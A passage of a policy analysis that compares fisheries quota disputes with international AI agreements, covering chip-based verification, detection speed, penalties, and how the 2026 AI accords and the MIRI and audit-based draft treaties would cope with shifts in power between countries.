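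Little evidence yet shows what the measures have achieved. Kommersant's *Рыба вышла из сети* (2026) reported that wholesale mackerel prices in Russia had risen by almost 64 per cent in a year because of smaller quotas and sanctions. But the article appeared five days after the measures took effect, so the measures cannot explain the rise. If anything, higher prices increase the incentive to catch more. The scientists raised their catch advice for 2027 a month after the measures, which was also too soon for the measures to be the reason.

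Russia remains in NEAFC and attended its annual session in November, where the head of the Russian delegation, Kirill Kolonchin, complained that members had still not agreed on quota shares and urged them to keep to the recommended catch (Sedova (2026), in *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике*). By the earlier test, Russia looks more like a dissatisfied country than a cheat, since it announced its quota openly. Cutting off its access to fuel and ports may make its fishing more expensive, but will not settle what its quota share should be.

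### What members of an AI agreement can check

Fishing countries usually know roughly what the others catch, but members of an AI agreement would know much less about each other's AI activities. The table shows what they could find out with existing methods.

| What members examine | What they can establish now | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Where the largest sites are, and how far construction has got | What the computers inside are doing |
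| Power use | Roughly how much computing a known site can support | Whether that computing trains models or serves customers |
| Chips | Approximate sales by the main manufacturers | Where each chip is now, and who is using it |
| Model tests | What released or submitted models can do | What undeclared models can do, and how much compute went into any model |

The evidence is best for the largest and slowest activities. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which satellites can photograph during the months of construction. Members have much less evidence once a data centre exists for legitimate reasons, because it can switch from permitted to forbidden work without looking any different. None of the four methods would show whether a jump in capability came from better training techniques, so inspectors would also need access to records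 of what the chips had been used for.

Aarne and Petrie propose to fill this gap with chips that each have an added security processor to verify their use. To make sure nobody had tampered with the chips, an international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Each bloc could station its own representatives in the factories. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more closely.

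With that sample, the chance of picking at least one of n compromised devices in a batch would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices and 95 per cent for 3,000. Large schemes would therefore be the hardest to hide, and training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would probably stay outside the system, but they do not expect this to prevent the system from governing the most powerful models.

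One proposal for countries that do not trust each other's engineers is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, so that the device locks if the two disagree. Its proponents think members could expand a basic system fairly quickly but would need longer to reach a high degree of assurance. Until then, an agreement would have to depend mainly on visible construction, chip records, inspections and national intelligence.

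### Fast detection and equal losses

Aarne and Petrie argue that such an agreement could be stable if members detected violations quickly and would all lose about equally if it broke down. Quick detection would give a cheat only a short head start. If losses were about equal, no member could profit by causing a collapse or win concessions by threatening one.

Quick detection works best between evenly matched states. In the simple model described earlier, a state that values victory at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent will break the agreement if its chance of winning the race that follows exceeds about 74 per cent. Suppose each month of undetected work adds five percentage points to that chance.

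| Position of the state | Chance of winning if it breaks the agreement openly | Undetected work needed before breaking it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 20% | About 11 months |
| Behind | 35% | About 8 months |
| Equal | 50% | About 5 months |
| Ahead | 65% | About 2 months |
| Far ahead | 80% | None |

Inspectors who found every violation within four months would be fast enough to deter either of two equal states, but too slow if one state had a 65 per cent chance of winning. No inspection could deter a state with an 80 per cent chance, because it could break the agreement in the open. Members should therefore watch the leader most closely, even if the follower seems to have more reason to cheat. The leader's fear of accidents may restrain it better than inspectors can. If winning without a catastrophe is worth 1.5 and the leader put the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent, even certain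 victory would be worth only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, less than the 1 it gets by keeping the agreement.

Whether members have equal amounts to lose also depends on the balance between them at the time. A and B had equal amounts to lose at signing, but once B caught up, only A had anything to lose, until the payment left each with 12.5 to lose. Members would have to keep making such adjustments as the gap changed.

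Limits built into the chips would not do this for them. If every governed chip stopped working when the agreement ended, all members would lose their chips, but the leader would keep its trained models, and the country best able to manufacture new chips would recover first.

Even the prospect of equal losses from a collapse does little to prevent small violations. If a collapse would cost B 12.5 a year, A can cheat in ways that cost B 10 and B will still prefer to stay. Members need penalties milder than ending the agreement, because they are unlikely to end it over a minor breach.

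### Who can still impose a penalty after a shift

A penalty that works at signing may be useless later, or may have moved into other hands.

| Penalty | Who can impose it at signing | After the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Members with large markets | Mostly the same members, unless the target has found other buyers |
| Withholding chips | Countries that make advanced chips or the machinery for them | The same countries, but with little effect on a target that makes its own |
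| Cutting off models and data centres | The leader | Both strong members, against weaker ones but hardly against each other |
| Forfeiting a deposit | The third party that holds it | The same third party, if the deposit has kept its value |

Trade restrictions would probably hold up best if the capability gap changed, since a country can lose its lead in AI and still have a large market. But they are costly for both sides, and the Faroes' turn to Russia shows that they can weaken with use. The United States could hurt China much more by withholding chips now than it could once China made enough of its own. Cutting off access to models is the easiest penalty to impose and reverse, but it would lose most of its force once the follower's models matched the leader's.

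Most of these penalties would also do little to deter the leader. A leader can withhold chips and models from a follower, but the follower has little to withhold in return. The Faroes were in that position against the EU, and their best response was to take the dispute to judges the EU did not control. A follower in an AI agreement would need something similar, such as a deposit from the leader that an independent office could release.

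A fast response would matter more for AI than it did for herring. The EU's measures came almost five months after the Faroes announced their quota, and a company has built a frontier data centre in four months. An AI agreement could shorten the delay by giving an accused member two weeks to explain a discrepancy and then sending in inspectors. If they confirmed a violation, or the member refused to admit them, the others would immediately suspend its access to shared data centres and models. Members could quickly restore access if the inspectors were wrong. Forfeiting the deposit and restricting trade would require a further decision, because those penalties are harder to undo.

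The accused member should not be able to block that decision or exempt itself, as Russia could by objecting at NEAFC. But the other members should not be able to impose the heavier penalties by a simple vote, since they may gain from a rival's smaller allowance. The accused member would have some protection if an office had to publish its evidence and the member could appeal to judges from countries outside the dispute. The office would also have to apply the same limit to the member's accusers, which NEAFC did not do when it capped Russia's mackerel catch.

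## How the AI accords and draft treaties of 2025 and 2026 measure up

No government has yet accepted an international limit on training AI models, so penalties of this kind have nothing to enforce. Governments and companies have adopted several declarations since September 2026, and researchers published detailed treaty proposals before then. Six features show whether such a text could survive a shift in which countries benefit: a sharing rule, compensation for members that would otherwise lose, review dates or triggers, exit terms, entry terms, and enforcement.

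The adopted texts contain almost none of these features. They require so little of their signers that none has much reason to leave, but for the same reason they would do little to restrain an AI race. The drafts require far more, and a shift in which countries benefit would seriously strain them.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries an agreement would most need, have put very little in writing. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of a need for some "joint guardrails"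 without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

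The talks limit neither compute nor models, so the two governments have nothing to divide or enforce. Either could let the dialogue lapse without losing anything. The incident channel is the most useful part, because a government alarmed by an accident or a sudden jump in the other's capability could ask for an explanation before assuming the other had cheated.

Chip sales matter more to the balance between the two countries, but no joint agreement covers them. The American government alone decides whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and it can withdraw a licence without breaking a promise. These sales could serve as a side payment only if China gave something in return and both sides wrote down the terms.

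On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN has not yet set terms for the framework.

### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies in Paris on 9 November to sign a declaration known as the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the opportunities and risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global". The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*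 (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The signers agreed to build a common framework for testing advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and alert one another to serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That wording leaves a company considerable room to decide that a test is not appropriate.

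Governments without leading developers gain the most, since they would learn more about models they do not control. The companies carry most of the burden, and rivals that did not sign, such as Google and Meta, avoid it. The declaration has no sharing rule, payments, review date or exit terms. Its only entry term is that it "remains open to new endorsements", as the Prime Minister of Canada put it.

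Enforcement falls to national authorities, which is a problem because the United States and China did not sign. American companies promised to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but their government has not promised to set any under the declaration. This is like some of the boats in a fishery signing an agreement without the country that licenses them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth.

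The Call could still help with measurement. A formula or a trigger clause needs test results that all members accept, and a standard format for those results would be a start. But the mackerel countries also had shared science, and it did not settle how to divide the catch. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would at least put the standards before the United States and China, both G20 members.

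### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Six weeks before the Paris meeting, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call.

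The frontier AI safety accord that President Trump and tech companies signed has four layers of controls and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

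The accord has firmer dates than the Paris Call. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls are due a month later, according to a December 2026 Reuters report. These deadlines are for carrying out the accord and do not commit anyone to reopen its terms if the balance between the companies changes.

A domestic accord can work without most of the six items because its members are subject to a higher authority. If a company that was falling behind dropped its controls, Congress could make them compulsory. A foreign government would gain little assurance from auditors hired by American companies, but the auditors' records could give international inspectors something to check if the United States later joined a treaty.

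### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute MIRI. It has 15 articles, with reasons for each. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

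Article IV would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI used about 21 times that many to train GPT-4. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have 120 days to move any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

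The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger could at the start of that period.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and inspects data centres. The head of that body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

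Every member would gain if the halt reduced the danger. On income and security, a country that is behind in AI does better than the leader, because both get the same cap and the same vote. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In return, the United States' rival would also stop, and inspectors would check that it had.

The draft has no payments between countries. Its main inducement is access to chips, with "a presumption of approval" for sales to members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. Article XV is meant to stop a recipient from leaving with the chips. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or destroy its large chip clusters. If the other members could enforce this, B's outside option in the earlier example would not rise with each delivery.

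This requirement goes beyond anything that Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. A state willing to defy the others would be unlikely to hand over its data centres before withdrawing. It would more likely formally stay in the agreement but stop admitting inspectors, much as happened under the salmon treaty.

A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors may enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Penalties range from extra monitoring to sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb facilities to stop the development of superintelligence, and other members promise not to retaliate.

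These procedures work much better against small countries than against the two largest. The Council must approve any inspection or finding of violation by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused country from the decision. The United States or China could therefore block a case against itself, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and act alone. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by giving both countries independent verification programmes and access to everything the technical body learns.

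They do not expect governments to sign such a treaty soon, and outline a possible path to one in six stages. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, the second includes secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs, and the third includes negotiations on binding limits. The incident channel announced in September fits the second stage, but the two governments have not issued the joint declaration.

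### When China draws level and a third country reaches the cap

Suppose the United States and China sign this draft when the best American model has taken 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the cap. Neither country may train anything as large again, so the American lead would then consist mostly of models that predate the agreement. If training methods still improved threefold a year, a Chinese model trained at the cap, and so within the rules, would match the old American one after about four years. If the research restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, it would take about 11 years.

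This would not require new formal terms, because China already has an equal cap and an equal vote, and has no national share to renegotiate. In this respect the draft is better suited to a shift than the naval treaty was. The pressure on the agreement would come from the United States, whose companies would lose income and whose government would lose a security advantage.

Article IV would probably be the first clause to come under strain. The United States would need China's consent to lower the cap for more than 30 days, and it would lose its chips if it left. But an American inspector may refuse a Chinese training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations without anyone else's agreement. The draft sets no deadline for the decision and does not require a reason. China could refuse American runs in return.

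The halt on larger models, which matters most to Scher and colleagues, would survive such a quarrel. But permitted work on medium-sized models could stop in both countries, ending much of the income that makes staying in the agreement worthwhile. The technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but either Council member can veto an exemption. A deadline for decisions and a published reason for each refusal would make the veto harder to abuse.

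Now suppose that a third country, perhaps a Gulf state, becomes able to train at the cap, which would be much easier than reaching the frontier. Under the draft's own assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 of them would need about 12 days. At 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $31 million. Dozens of governments could afford that, so the Council would have to deal with one newcomer after another.

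| Country | What it can do alone | What needs the consent of others |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after losing its lead | Refuse Chinese training runs; give notice and surrender its chips | Keep a lower cap beyond 30 days |
| China, after catching up | Refuse American training runs; veto a lower cap | Buy chip-making equipment from other members |
| Third country inside the agreement | Train below 10²² operations; propose amendments; give notice and surrender its chips | Train above 10²² operations; get a vote on the Council |
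| Third country outside the agreement | Use chips that it already has or can make | Buy chips from members |

Inside the agreement, the third country would need American and Chinese approval for its medium-sized training runs but would have no equivalent say over theirs. It would probably ask for a seat on the Council. Scher's draft allows new members if both existing ones agree, but each has a reason to refuse the other's ally. The Council could invite the newcomer to join debates but not vote, which is roughly the position Iceland rejected in the mackerel talks.

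The newcomer would have less bargaining power than Iceland did, though, because most countries have to buy their chips from suppliers that the agreement would control. Its bargaining power would be greatest before it joined, when it could hold out for better terms. If it stayed out and trained above the cap, members could respond with sanctions and eventually force. The threat of force is more serious than any that fishing countries faced, but members may hesitate to carry it out against a friendly state.

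### A treaty built on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a less restrictive treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight, with auditors examining the models and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

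As with other rules on testing, the burden would fall first on the leading developers. Such duties work fairly well when newcomers emerge inside the treaty, because they apply to any developer that crosses the threshold and members need not negotiate a share for it.

How many countries this affects depends on the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The 1,000 chips in the previous example would pass the lowest in 17 minutes and the highest in almost four months.

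Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want member states to meet at least once a year to revise it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it every couple of months. Both intervals are much shorter than the three years between review conferences in the draft by Scher and colleagues, although the technical body in that draft can propose new thresholds at any time. Revising a threshold keeps it matched to the danger but does not address whether each member still gains by staying in the agreement.

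The power to pause is the hardest part to protect from national interest. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, and cite the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Decisions to pause would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes had to prove danger, the leading country would usually carry on. If developers had to prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil propose, the leading country would often have to stop first, which would give other countries time to catch up.

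Some countries would not trust the network either. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would be very unlikely to let officials from those places halt its developers unless a Chinese institute had the same power over American developers.

### The six items compared

| Item | US-China talks | Paris Call | White House Accord | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
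|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rule | None | None | None, as only one country takes part | None, but one training cap for all | One threshold for all |
| Compensation | None | None | None reported | Access to chips, but no payments | Not among the core terms |
| Review dates or triggers | None announced | None | Deadlines for carrying it out | Conference every three years, no trigger | Flexible structure, to adapt to new research |
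| Exit terms | None announced | None | None reported, but voluntary | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | Not among the core terms |
| Entry terms | None | Open to new signers | None reported | Open to all states, but Council seats left to negotiation | Duties start when a developer crosses the threshold |
| Enforcement | None | National authorities | Auditors and company boards, no legal force | Inspections, sanctions and force | Institutes can pause development |

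The two research proposals focus on stopping dangerous development and include much less on how to divide the benefits of AI. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that global inequality is important but leave it out of their review because the proposals they discuss do not directly address it. That is reasonable for a paper about safety, but a member that feels short-changed can bring down a safety agreement as easily as a commercial one.

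Scher and colleagues leave out payments largely because they expect countries to join once leaders understand the danger. Security and access to AI infrastructure would be added incentives, and sanctions could follow if those failed. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. In the simple model described earlier, a state with a 75 per cent chance of winning a race would be almost indifferent between keeping and breaking an agreement at that level of risk. But the model treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. A government that considered extinction far worse would stay in at a much lower risk of extinction, so the case for doing without payments depends on current and future leaders sharing that judgement.

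They don't name further Council members because, they argue, powerful states will join only if it suits their interests, so the seats will depend on each state's bargaining position at the time. A small Council can also change the rules quickly. But every new seat would require a separate negotiation, probably after the applicant had become strong enough to cause trouble, as Iceland had when the mackerel countries finally admitted it.

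The duration is open-ended because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think the pause of about five years that Finke proposes might not be enough, and that leaders could end a longer one early. They suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a record over several years of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), but leave the details open. They also considered stronger barriers to withdrawal, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but chose what they call "minimal deterrence methods".

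The draft treaty gives no explicit reason for omitting national shares. The most likely reason is that a cap on each training run does not need them. But Article VI also lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth but not stockpiling. Members would then have a fixed total of new chips and no rule for dividing it, which is the position the herring countries have been in for most of the past decade.
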